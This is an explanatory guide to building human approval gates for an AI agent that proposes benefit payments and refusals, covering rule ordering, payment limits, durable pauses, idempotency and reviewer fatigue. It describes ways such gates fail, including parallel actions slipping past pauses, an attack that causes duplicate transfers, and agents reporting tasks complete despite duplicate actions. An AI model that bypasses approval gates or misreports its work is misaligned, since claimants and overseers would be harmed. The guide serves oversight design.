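| Ask for a document | Yes, with a second letter | Low | Runs freely |
| Pay less than 1,000 euros | Partly, by recovering the money | Moderate | Runs with notice |
| Pay 1,000 euros or more | Partly, by recovering the money | High | Waits |
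| Refuse a claim | Only after the claimant has gone without | High | Waits |
| Change a claimant's bank details | Often too late | High | Forbidden |
| Change the approval rules | Often too late | High | Forbidden |

A tool's name can hide the real effect of an action. If a claimant asks for 900 euros and the agent proposes 400, the software records a payment, but the agency has refused more than half the claim. Partial awards like this should wait for approval, as refusals do. Similarly, if a claim closes automatically when the claimant misses the deadline for sending a document, the agent's request for that document can lead to a refusal that nobody approved. The closure should wait for a caseworker, even though the letter requesting the document was sent without approval.

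"Run with notice" only helps if someone can act on the notice. If the agency sends its payments to the bank in one batch each evening, a caseworker can remove a doubtful payment during the day, but if payments leave at once, the notice only records them. Either way, nobody has reviewed the decision in the sense Article 22 of the GDPR requires, so the agency can use this treatment only where national law authorises automated awards.

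These ratings are looser than AWS's suggested baseline, which requires one reviewer even for low-risk changes and would make all 2,000 of the agency's proposals wait. The looser treatment is defensible for document requests if the agent can only fill in fixed letters and send them to the address on file. It is harder to defend for small payments, where it depends on another check, such as a conventional program that recalculates the amount from the case data.

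How much oversight an action needs can depend on the environment in which the agent takes it. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes letting agents change software freely in development, notifying people of changes in the staging environment used for final tests, and requiring approval in live service. The agency could likewise let its agent refuse made-up claims in a test system without approval.

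### Deny, allow, ask

Once the agency has rated the actions, it can turn the ratings into rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that checks rules in a fixed order. Deny rules first block forbidden actions, then allow rules let low-risk actions run, and all remaining actions go to a person.

Products check these rules in different orders, and the difference can let a payment go out without a person's approval. Docker's *Permissions*, a guide to its agent software, gives the order as deny, allow, ask, so an ask rule can't override an allow rule that also matches. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks deny, then ask, then allow, so an ask rule overrides even a more specific allow rule. The table applies both orders to two ways of writing the agency's payment rules.

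| Rules | Proposed payment | Deny, allow, ask | Deny, ask, allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all payments; ask from 1,000 euros | 5,000 euros | Runs | Waits |
| Allow all payments; ask from 1,000 euros | 400 euros | Runs | Runs |
| Allow below 1,000 euros; ask about all payments | 5,000 euros | Waits | Waits |
| Allow below 1,000 euros; ask about all payments | 400 euros | Runs | Waits |

When rules are checked in the order deny, allow, ask, the agency has to keep its allow rules narrow. A developer who moved the first pair of rules unchanged from one product to the other would remove the approval gate from large payments.

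An action that matches no rule should wait. The agency wrote its rules for the tools it had at the time, and a new tool may do something nobody has rated. Holding a harmless action only delays it, whereas running a harmful one may cost a claimant their rent. Claude Code does this with system commands, requesting approval when it can't fully parse one. Singapore advises denying actions that no approval policy covers, which also stops them from running, but holding them alerts someone to the gap in the rules. The request should go first to whoever maintains the rules, because a caseworker may not know what the new tool does.

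It is worth checking how a product handles calls that no rule covers. In Docker's software, this depends on the "safety mode". The balanced mode runs calls labelled safe and requests approval for the rest, while the restricted mode, meant for unattended work, denies the rest. The autonomous mode runs everything that no rule blocks, even calls that the agent's author has written ask rules for, so an agency using it could have a careful list of ask rules and still have no approval gate.

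### Why fixed rules should decide

A policy engine is software that applies written rules to a request and returns a fixed answer. Kaptein and colleagues argue that its answers must be deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same result. An auditor can then reproduce any decision from the record. If a language model made these decisions, one refusal might wait for a caseworker while a nearly identical one went out without review, and the agency would struggle to explain the difference to the second claimant.

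Because documents can mislead a model, AWS treats the model's risk rating as an optional input that fixed rules must recheck. The safest version for the agency lets the model move an action from "run" to "wait", for example because a payslip looks forged, but never from "wait" to "run". A misleading document could still keep the model from adding a check, but it couldn't make the model remove one.

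*Magentic-UI* (2026) describes a less strict approach for an agent that can use a web browser. Developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. A language model judges only the "maybe" cases, such as clicking a button, which might open a menu or place an order. This makes sense for a browser, because nobody can list every button in advance. But the agency knows exactly what `refuse_claim` does, so it has little reason to let a model decide whether that action needs approval.

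The main counterexample comes from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, on most of its plans, a model-based classifier reviews tool calls in place of approval prompts. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval if the agent can't make progress. Replacing prompts with a classifier appeals to programmers, who face many prompts and can usually restore earlier code. Fixed rules still take precedence, so a user's ask rules produce a prompt even in auto mode.

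How well a fixed rule works depends on what it matches. Anthropic warns that a rule against a particular system command won't catch the same program started another way. A rule about the amount in a `pay_benefit` call is much harder to evade, as long as the agent can't also reach the payment system through a general-purpose shell.

### Several small payments

Suppose the agent pays the same claimant 400 euros a day for three days. Each payment is below 1,000 euros, so a rule that checks each call separately allows all three, and the claimant receives 1,200 euros without any caseworker's approval. The cause might be fraud, or an agent that keeps retrying a payment it wrongly treats as failed.

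Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, compare two kinds of rule that differ in just this way. One denies a transfer if its amount exceeds a cap. The other adds the amount to what the team has already spent in the past 24 hours and compares the total with a limit. The agency's version could be:

> ask when paid(claimant, last 30 days) + amount ≥ 1,000 euros

Monday's payment brings the total to 400 euros and Tuesday's to 800, so both run. Wednesday's would bring it to 1,200, so it waits. The agency should keep a similar total for each bank account, since a fraudster may have ten claims that all pay into the same one. If several agents can make payments, they must share the totals. Hsu and colleagues point out that a group of agents can carry out an action that none could complete alone, with one fetching the data, another preparing the transaction and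 a third submitting it.

Checks against a running total can fail when payments are proposed close together. Suppose a claimant has received 200 euros this month and the agent proposes two payments of 450 euros almost at once. If the software checks both before recording either, each check finds a total of 650 euros and both payments run, bringing the total to 1,100. Peng and Wu tested this with 256 transfers competing for a budget that had room for 50. Two setups that checked the total first and recorded the payment afterwards let through about 80. Setups that protected the total between checking it and recording the payment let through exactly 50. The test was designed to make transfers collide, so the agency, with 500 payments spread over a day, would see far fewer collisions. But protecting the total takes little work if the totals and payments are in one database, so there is no good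 reason to skip it.

Payments waiting for approval should also count towards the total. Otherwise, smaller payments can use up the allowance before a caseworker finishes reviewing the pending ones. In Peng and Wu's tests, reserving the amount in advance preserved every pending approval. When the software only rechecked the budget at the end, competing transfers had used it up, so the software rejected payments that a person had already approved.

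Some rules must depend on what the agent has seen as well as what it has spent. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A limit on the amount can't guarantee that the right person gets the refund. The rule has to make the agent look up last week's transactions first, and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them. The agency could likewise allow `pay_benefit` only for the amount that its benefits calculator returned for that claim.

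Kaptein and colleagues argue that many serious violations come from a sequence of actions rather than any single one. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be fine, but sending the email after reading the file may be a leak. The policy engine can keep a few values for each task, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read and whether a person has approved anything, and update them after every step so that it doesn't have to reread the whole history.

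### What an approval can unlock

Kaptein and colleagues claim that human approval is an action a policy invokes, not a policy in itself. Requiring a human in the loop leaves open when to request approval, what to show the reviewer, and what the agent may do after approval, so these have to be specified separately. For example, a reviewer who sees one payment of 400 euros has no reason to object unless a rule has added up the earlier payments.

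Requiring a person to approve every action is a simple policy, but at the agency it would mean 2,000 requests a day, which caseworkers would soon approve without reading.

Of the three, the easiest to get wrong is which actions an approval allows. One of the sample policies from Kaptein and colleagues blocks a high-risk agent's external actions if no human approval appears earlier in the task. Read literally, this policy would let a single approval unlock every external action that followed in the task. If the agent handled a batch of claims as one task, a caseworker who approved the first refusal would also allow the agent to send the rest without review.

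There should also be limits on what a person can approve. *Trident* (2026) describes a design in which an administrator writes a root policy, which in one example caps payments to approved suppliers at 5,000 dollars. A language model then writes a narrower policy for each task. A person can approve an action outside the narrower policy only if the root policy allows it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) makes a related distinction between an agent's ability to start an operation and the organisation's authority to permit it.

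The agency's deny rules should work like the root policy. If a caseworker could approve the agent's changes to bank details, a convincing forged letter would be enough to redirect someone's benefits. Caseworkers can make genuine changes directly in the case system after contacting the claimant.

### Standing approvals

A standing approval lets a person approve a pattern of actions once, and matching actions then run without another request. AWS notes that the person therefore makes the judgment when granting the approval, rather than at each action. This is reasonable when the matching actions are so alike that a reviewer would learn nothing new by checking each one.

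Regular benefits are a good example. Suppose a caseworker awards someone 1,200 euros a month in housing support. The first payment needs a decision, but the next five repeat it. The caseworker could approve all six at once, within limits:

- The scope is one claim, one amount and one bank account.
- The approval expires after six payments or six months, whichever comes first.
- Any change in the claimant's income, address or bank details revokes it.

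The software has to check these limits each time it makes a payment. If it checked them only when scheduling payments, a revocation in March wouldn't stop a payment already scheduled for April.

Refusals should never have standing approval. AWS would likewise exclude higher-risk operations, or require someone to reconfirm them at set intervals.

Scope and expiry can vary within one product. In Claude Code, permission to edit files lasts until the session ends, while "don't ask again" for a command can apply to all future sessions in the same code repository. Anthropic offers these options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. The agency should adopt the same rule, so that caseworkers can grant a standing approval only when they can see on the screen everything it would allow.

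### Where 220 comes from, and who may change it

Each day, 380 of the agency's proposals are smaller payments that grant the claim in full and keep the claimant's 30-day total below 1,000 euros. The example assumes no standing approvals.

| Proposal | Number per day | Treatment | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a document | 1,400 | Runs freely | 0 |
| Pay less than 1,000 euros | 380 | Runs with notice | 0 |
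| Pay 1,000 euros or more | 120 | Waits | 120 |
| Refuse a claim | 100 | Waits | 100 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 220 |

The payment threshold is the only approval rule the agency can adjust freely. If every payment had to wait, the agency would have 600 approvals a day, and it would have to work this way if national law didn't authorise automated awards. If no payment had to wait, only the 100 daily refusals would need approval. With a threshold of 1,000 euros, the agent can pay out at most just under 380,000 euros a day without prior review. Most of that money will be correctly paid, so the actual loss would be lower than this maximum.

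A lower threshold catches more wrong payments but gives caseworkers less time for each refusal, unless the agency hires more of them. It also makes more people wait for money they are entitled to. A higher threshold has the opposite effects and makes fraud just below it more profitable. The length of the 30-day window also matters, because someone who receives 300 euros a month never reaches 1,000 euros in 30 days but receives 3,600 euros over a year.

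Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule in a record-only mode, such as AWS's `LOG_ONLY`, before enforcing it, which would let the agency measure these effects. A month of records at 500 euros would show how many more payments would wait, and caseworkers could check a sample of those to see how many were wrong.

The choice involves public money and claimants' welfare, so the senior official who runs the benefits programme should make it, rather than the developer who types the number into a rule or the head of the review team, who has an interest in a shorter queue. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes that the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, or another named senior official, be responsible for completing, approving and publishing its impact assessment. The agency's official should similarly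 sign each change to the threshold and give a reason. If the reason is that reviewers can't keep up, the official should look at staffing before raising the limit.

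## Pausing, approving and resuming an action safely

After the agent proposes an action, software can lose the request, pay a claimant twice or carry out something the caseworker didn't approve. To prevent this, the agency has to decide which component may move a proposal forward and what that component must check first.

### The states of a proposal

A state machine lists the conditions something can be in and the permitted moves between them. Each of the 220 proposals the agency reviews daily starts as "proposed" and becomes "pending" once the software has stored it. A caseworker then marks it "approved" or "refused", and if nobody decides in time it becomes "expired". An approved proposal is "executing" while the software carries it out, and ends as "done" or "failed". If the caseworker refuses the agent's proposal to refuse a claim, the claim stays open.

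| Move | Component that makes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed to pending | Gateway | The rules require approval |
| Pending to approved or refused | Approval application | An authorised caseworker has decided |
| Pending to expired | Workflow engine | The final deadline has passed |
| Approved to expired | Executor | The approval is too old, or the facts have changed |
| Approved to executing | Executor | Every check has passed |
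| Executing to done or failed | Executor | The benefits or payment system has confirmed the result |

The executor is a small program that does nothing except carry out approved proposals. The agent appears nowhere in the table because all it can do is create a proposal. In outline, the code looks like this:

```
propose(call):                           # gateway
    store call, hash(call), facts, state = PENDING
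    notify a reviewer

decide(item, reviewer, answer):          # approval application
    if item is PENDING and reviewer may decide it:
        state = APPROVED or REFUSED

final_deadline(item):                    # workflow engine
    if item is PENDING:
        state = EXPIRED; alert the team leader

execute(item):                           # executor
    in one database transaction:
        stop unless item is APPROVED
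        if approval too old, or hash or facts changed:
            state = EXPIRED; propose again; stop
        state = EXECUTING
    result = run(stored call, key = item.id)
    if result is certain: state = DONE or FAILED
    otherwise: leave as EXECUTING and investigate
```

`decide`, `final_deadline` and `execute` each check a stored proposal's current state before changing it. If two caseworkers open the same proposal and one approves it while the other refuses it, the database accepts the first answer, and the second caseworker sees that a colleague has already decided.

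"Failed" should mean that the payment definitely didn't go out. If the connection drops before the payment system replies, nobody knows whether the payment went out, so the proposal stays in "executing" until the executor or a person finds out.

### Why the agent must not hold the credentials

Only the executor should have the password for sending refusals and payments, since an agent that had it could bypass the gate. Podala Narasimha's design assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. The tool servers hold the passwords and never include them in their replies, so the agent can't leak them. The agent also has no network route to the systems it manages, and those systems check each request themselves as a second barrier. The agency's benefits system could likewise reject any refusal that doesn't come from the executor's account.

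A pause inside the agent's own framework is a weak safeguard. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks. Five of them, including LangGraph, Microsoft's Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK, can request approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch that had requested approval, and an action running in parallel went ahead while the person was still deciding.

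When Khan tested real models with unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The fault didn't appear in a more natural set of customer service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time. The agency shouldn't rely on that, because if the agent proposed a refusal and a letter announcing it in the same turn, the letter might go out first. It is safer to make the letter part of the refusal, so that the executor carries out both or neither.

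Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every action must pass through. The gate blocked all the violations found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change, but it works only if the agent has no other route to the outside world.

### Waiting for days

The simplest way to wait for a caseworker's answer is to keep the program running, but a restart during the wait would erase the request. A durable pause stores what the program needs to continue, then lets it stop. Products differ in what they store and, more importantly, in what they run again when the program resumes.

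| Method | Example | What the software stores | What runs again on resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | LangGraph | The agent's state at the pause | The whole step that contains the pause |
| Callback token | AWS Step Functions | The workflow's position | Nothing before the pause |
| Event history | Temporal | A log of events and results | The workflow's code, with stored results in place of outside calls |

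In LangGraph, an open-source framework from LangChain, developers build an agent as a graph of steps called nodes. According to LangChain, calling `interrupt()` inside a node saves the graph's state and waits indefinitely. The application resumes the graph with the same thread identifier and the person's answer. Live systems should save the state in a database, since a copy in memory wouldn't survive a restart.

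When a paused run resumes, LangGraph restarts the node from its first line. Suppose one node calls the model to decide what to do with claim 1042, emails the claimant that the claim is under review, pauses for approval and then sends the refusal. When the caseworker approves on Monday, the first two steps run again, so the claimant gets a second email. Worse, the second model call may produce a different reason for refusing, in which case the agency sends a letter that the caseworker never saw.

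The solution is to split the work across three nodes. The first gets the proposal from the model and stores it, the second only pauses, and the third passes the stored proposal to the executor. LangChain gives similar advice for cases where people approve actions in another system, as the agency's caseworkers would. The agent should submit the job and save its identifier before pausing. When it resumes, it should look up the decision in that system and treat the resume message only as a sign that someone has come back.

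Temporal, an open-source workflow engine, separates a workflow's code from its "activities", the steps that interact with outside systems. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a model proposes an action, and if the action is risky, the workflow waits for a person's answer, which arrives as a message called a signal. The workflow uses no computing power while it waits. When the signal arrives, Temporal reruns the workflow's code from the start, but takes the results of finished activities from its log instead of repeating them.

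This works only if the code takes the same path every time. In *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*, a guide from Temporal, Phillip therefore tells developers not to read the clock, generate random numbers or make network calls directly in workflow code. A call to a language model belongs in an activity for the same reason. Its first answer is then in the log, and the workflow reuses that answer when it resumes.

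Temporal ends a workflow whose log reaches 51,200 events. Phillip estimates that one approval with reminders and escalation produces 40 to 80 events. A single workflow handling all 220 of the agency's daily approvals would reach the limit in three to six days, so each proposal should have its own workflow.

Khan also tested Temporal and found that its design prevents the repeated actions but not the parallel ones. The agency would still need the executor to control which actions go out during a pause.

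### Carrying out an action only once

An action can also run twice because of a network fault. Suppose the executor sends the payment system a request to pay 1,200 euros and gets no reply. The claimant may receive 2,400 euros if the executor retries, or nothing if it doesn't.

An idempotency key is an identifier that makes a repeated request take effect only once. Suppose the executor sends a payment with the key `approval-7731` and gets no reply. It sends the payment again with the same key. If the first request went through, the payment system matches the key and returns the original result without paying again.

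*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking whether a payment arrived is not enough to make a retry safe. Suppose the executor sends a payment at 10:00 and gives up waiting at 10:01. It checks the ledger, finds no payment and sends another at 10:02. The first request, which was only slow, then takes effect at 10:03. Until then, it looked exactly like a lost request, so no amount of checking could have told them apart. Waiting longer helps only if the agency knows the longest possible delay, and few payment systems publish one.

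Li measured how often agents repeated an action after a fault, in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models almost never repeated the action, because they checked first. When the first request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs. Li injected the faults deliberately, so these figures don't show how often faults occur. Offering a key on every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

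The executor should therefore create the key, and the agent should have no access to it. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack that depends on the agent creating the key. An agent sends 500 dollars to Bob, whose server then returns a reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer, the model writes a new reference number, and the bank accepts the second transfer as a new one. The paper surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once.

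The key should come from the approval's identifier. *Agent-First Tool API* instead computes it from chosen parts of the request and, by default, recognises a repeat for 24 hours. That would be too short for the agency, because if a payment got stuck on Friday evening and someone retried it on Monday morning, it would count as new.

The receiving system also has to use the key to recognise repeats. In tests for *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), a permanent record of used approvals limited what the software sent out, but duplicates still occurred when the receiving system didn't recognise repeats. If the agency's payment system ignores keys, the executor must not retry by itself. It should leave the proposal in "executing" and have someone check the bank's records. Developers should also check whether their network library silently resends failed requests, as some do. In Li's tests, these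 hidden retries cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

### Tying the approval to one action

An approval should cover only the action shown on the caseworker's screen. Podala Narasimha does this with a hash, a short code computed from the tool's name and its exact arguments. The software stores the hash with the approval and computes it again before execution. If the agent, a programming error or an attacker has changed claim 1042 to claim 1043, the two hashes differ and the refusal doesn't go out.

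The software has to convert equivalent calls to the same form before hashing them, because payments of "1200" and "1200.00" are the same to a caseworker but have different hashes. For an approval, a false mismatch only means that the caseworker has to look again. It does more harm where software uses the hash to spot repeats, because the software treats the second version as new. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls that went undetected from 13.9% to 0.9%.

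Each approval should also work only once. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, matches a permit to the exact operation and arguments and uses it up when the call starts, even if the tool then fails. Under this rule, a payment that failed for a technical reason would need a caseworker's approval again. The agency can safely relax the rule if the payment system recognises keys, because a retry with the same key is still the same payment and the original approval covers it. Without keys, a retry might be a second payment, so a person should decide.

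Finally, the approval needs an expiry time, separate from the caseworker's deadline to answer. A caseworker might approve a payment within ten minutes, and the payment system might then be down for three days. The agency could let a payment approval lapse if the money hasn't gone out by the end of the next working day. After that, or after any change to the call, the software has to request a new approval.

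### Checking the facts again before execution

On Friday, a caseworker approves a payment of 1,200 euros for claim 1042. The day's payments have already gone to the bank, so this one will go out on Monday. On Saturday, someone logs in to the claimant's online account and changes the bank details. On Monday, the executor computes the hash of `pay_benefit(claim=1042, amount=1200)`, which matches because the claim number and amount haven't changed. The approval hasn't expired either, so the executor sends the money to an account that no caseworker has looked at.

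The hash didn't help because the call never included the account number, which the payment system looks up at the moment of payment. The claimant may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have the claimant's password. The executor can't distinguish between these cases, so it should stop the payment and have the software refer it to a caseworker.

The first repair is to put the account number into the stored proposal, show it on the approval screen and include it in the hash. The executor then instructs the bank to pay only that account. The second repair is to compare the stored facts with the case system just before execution. Both are necessary because, with only the first, the money would go to the old account, which the claimant may have closed.

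Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of it in agents based on language models, and it used 66 tasks. The researchers rewrote prompts, monitored the data for changes and merged the check and the action into one tool. Together, these measures reduced the share of runs with the flaw only from 12% to 8%. The agency can expect to do better with payments, because its executor is ordinary code that makes the same comparison every time.

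Human approval greatly lengthens the time between checking a fact and acting on it. An agent acting alone might use a fact seconds after checking it, but if it has to wait for a caseworker's approval, a weekend can pass first. LangChain therefore advises developers to read prices, stock levels and policies again after a long pause.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) ties each approval to the state of the task when the person gave it. In the paper's example, someone approves an invoice payment, and the company then blocks the supplier. The old approval no longer works, even though the payment call hasn't changed.

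If every change to a file cancelled the approval, caseworkers would have to review the same payments repeatedly, even after changes such as a new telephone number that don't affect whether someone should receive 1,200 euros. For payments, the executor might compare the bank account, the recorded income, the household, the status of the claim and the total paid in the last 30 days. For refusals, it should also check whether a new document has arrived, because a payslip that a claimant uploads on Sunday could be the missing evidence that led the agent to propose the refusal.

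The comparison and the move to "executing" have to happen in one database transaction, with the relevant records locked. Otherwise, someone could change the bank details between the two steps.

### When nobody answers

Caseworkers fall ill, go on holiday and overlook messages, so an approval request may go unanswered. AWS and Temporal's *Approval Pattern* both warn against waiting without a time limit. Inngest, which sells a similar workflow product, tells developers to write code for approval, rejection and no response.

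In Phillip's sample workflow, the approver gets reminders and a deadline. When the deadline passes, the workflow notifies a backup approver, who gets the same amount of time. If the backup doesn't answer either, the workflow rejects the request.

The sample needs changes before the agency can use it. By default the deadline and the interval between reminders are both 24 hours, so the first reminder falls due just as the deadline expires. An answer that arrives while the workflow is still notifying the backup gets erased. The code also accepts whatever email address comes with the decision, without checking that the sender is the approver.

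A caseworker may also click "approve" a minute after the deadline. A Temporal signal returns no result, so the screen could show that the approval went through even though the workflow had already moved on. Temporal recommends another type of message, called an update, when the person needs immediate confirmation. The caseworker would then see that the proposal had passed to a colleague.

Automatically rejecting an action when nobody answers is a reasonable default for a company's contracts, but at the agency it would leave someone without money whenever the agent had proposed a payment. Inngest suggests automatic rejection for high-risk actions such as deletions and also lists automatic approval as an option. The agency shouldn't use automatic approval, because an action harmless enough to go ahead without an answer didn't need to wait. The agency should instead change the rule that held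 the action.

No default is safe for someone who can't pay the rent until the agency decides. Even a refusal that waits can do harm, since the agent may have been wrong and the claimant is still without support. The remedy is to reach another person sooner. The agency could use these times:

| Proposal | Passes to another caseworker after | Goes to the team leader after | If still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
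| Refuse a claim | One working day | Two working days | The claim stays open and a person takes it over |
| Pay 1,000 euros or more | Four working hours | One working day | Nothing goes out and a person takes the claim over |
| Either, if the claimant risks eviction or has no money for food | One working hour | Two working hours | The duty manager decides the same day |

The software can recognise urgent cases from facts in the case system, such as an eviction notice. Where the law allows advances, the duty manager could pay part of the money at once and leave the full decision for later. Proposals should expire well before any legal deadline, and a named person should always be responsible for the claim after that.

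### Edits, batches and chains of agents

When a caseworker finds that a proposal is nearly right, LangGraph lets them edit the agent's saved state and continue. It can check the edited values, but only if the developer describes them in certain ways. If the developer supplies a plain JSON Schema, a common format for describing data, LangGraph displays the schema but doesn't check the values against it, so a typing error that turns 1,200 euros into 12,000 would pass.

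Treating every edit as a new proposal is safer. LangChain advises this for approvals outside the graph, where a changed request needs a new job. If a caseworker changes 1,200 euros to 1,500, the software closes the old proposal as refused, stores the new one with the caseworker as its author and runs all the rules on it again. The agency's rules for manually entered payments then determine whether the same caseworker may approve it. Those rules often require a second person to approve payments above a certain amount.

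Approving actions in batches saves time when the actions are alike. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) built a confirmation screen that lists the planned actions and lets the user confirm them all, remove individual ones or cancel everything. Each confirmation applies to only one conversation, so it can't release actions waiting in another.

At the agency, a batch of 30 payments should still be 30 proposals, each with its own hash, recheck and key. If the bank details have changed on one claim, the other 29 can go ahead. If the connection fails halfway, the executor can send all of them again, and the payment system will ignore those it has already made. The agency should exclude refusals from batches, as it does from standing approvals.

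Software that collects several answers also has to match each one to the right question. When a LangGraph node contains more than one pause, the framework matches answers to pauses by their order. If the code skips a pause when the node runs again, the answer about claim 1042 could go to claim 1043. For pauses in parallel branches, LangChain tells developers to label each answer with the identifier of its pause.

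In a chain of agents, one might read the documents, a second assess the claim and a third arrange the payment. The gate belongs at the payment step. The third agent shouldn't rely on a message from the second that "the caseworker has approved", because a model wrote that message. It should pass on the proposal's identifier, and the executor should look up the decision itself. Any agent that acts on the result, such as one that writes to claimants, should wait until the payment is "done" rather than "approved", because an approved payment can still fail.

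Chaining agents also causes more code to be repeated. If one LangGraph agent starts another inside a node and the second pauses, both restart from the beginning of their nodes when the run resumes. Temporal's example of chained human approvals requires approval at three levels of seniority, but the code checks only the level stated in each response, so one person could give all three approvals.

### How far researchers have tested these designs

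Research on this kind of gate is recent, and most evaluations don't measure whether the gate blocks unapproved actions. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* found that IBM's whole set of policies, only one of which is tool approval, raised task success by 15 to 38 percentage points. That result concerns following procedures and provides little evidence about approvals. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements.

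*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a system that a software company runs for retail chains. One model proposes an action, another reviews it, and a gateway that neither can bypass carries it out. Riskier calls wait in a stored "pending approval" state until a person confirms them. Across 537 real tasks, high-risk operations ran without review in 0.5% of cases, compared with 6.3% when the researchers removed the reviewing model. This is good evidence for a second check before execution, but a model did most of the reviewing, so the result doesn't show how well people would do. The researchers also didn't measure whether pending requests survived a restart.

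Sohail and Haider tested their system in 25 trials on business software. It completed 23 tasks and safely stopped the other two. With its permission filter, validation and confirmation turned off, it completed 17 and changed the wrong customer's record twice. In both cases the user had permission and the request was valid, so no other control blocked the change. The numbers are small, but a benefits agency should expect this error. Two claimants can have the same name, and only someone who looks at the proposal will notice that the agent picked the wrong one.

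Zhang and colleagues' software, EffectMatch, checks an action's effects as well as the request. Suppose a caseworker approves a refusal of housing support, and an old rule in the database also stops the claimant's disability benefit. The call matches the approval, and the system reports success. EffectMatch runs the change in a database transaction, lists everything that changed and compares the list with what the person approved. If they differ, it undoes the transaction.

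The researchers wrote down the approved result for each of 12 business tasks in advance, then introduced errors such as missing or altered values. EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results and accepted all 36 correct runs. A conventional setup, which undid changes only after an error message, accepted every altered value. The tasks ran in simulators, and someone had to specify each approved result exactly. That is feasible for refusals because the agency knows which records a refusal should change.

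EffectMatch can't undo a bank transfer, and neither can anything else in this group. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recent systems for restoring agents after a fault. Some keep outgoing actions in a queue until the work passes its checks, and others log each action so that a restored agent doesn't repeat it. All of them still have to find out what outside services did. The agency should therefore compare its own list of payments with the bank's statement every day, starting with any still marked "executing".

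## Choosing, equipping and checking the reviewers

The executor carries out whatever a caseworker approves, so the gate stops only the mistakes caseworkers notice. In experiments, people reviewing an AI system's work have missed many of its mistakes, even with training and only a few cases to judge. The benefits agency needs seven reviewers for its 220 approvals a day, a screen that makes the evidence easy to find, and regular checks on how many errors the reviewers catch.

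### How often people miss an AI system's mistakes

Doubts about human review are older than AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argued that human oversight doesn't reliably protect the public from a flawed algorithm. Green added that requiring oversight can do harm by giving government agencies false confidence in the algorithm and a way to avoid responsibility for the results.

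Two years later, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the reporting. At 1.2 seconds each, one caseworker could clear the agency's 100 daily refusals in two minutes.

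According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate proves little by itself because most of the commands were probably harmless, so the company also ran a test. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

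Anthropic used these results to promote the classifier that replaces the prompts, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so a caseworker with a family's file open may well be more careful. But many products rely on the same kind of prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent systems on the market. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people ceasing to pay close attention to such prompts.

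Professionals make similar mistakes even with far fewer cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got sound advice, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The wrong advice lowered the average score for diagnostic reasoning by 14 percentage points. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

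Experience makes reviewers less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

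People also tend not to know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained an error that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Asking a caseworker "Are you sure?" would therefore add little protection.

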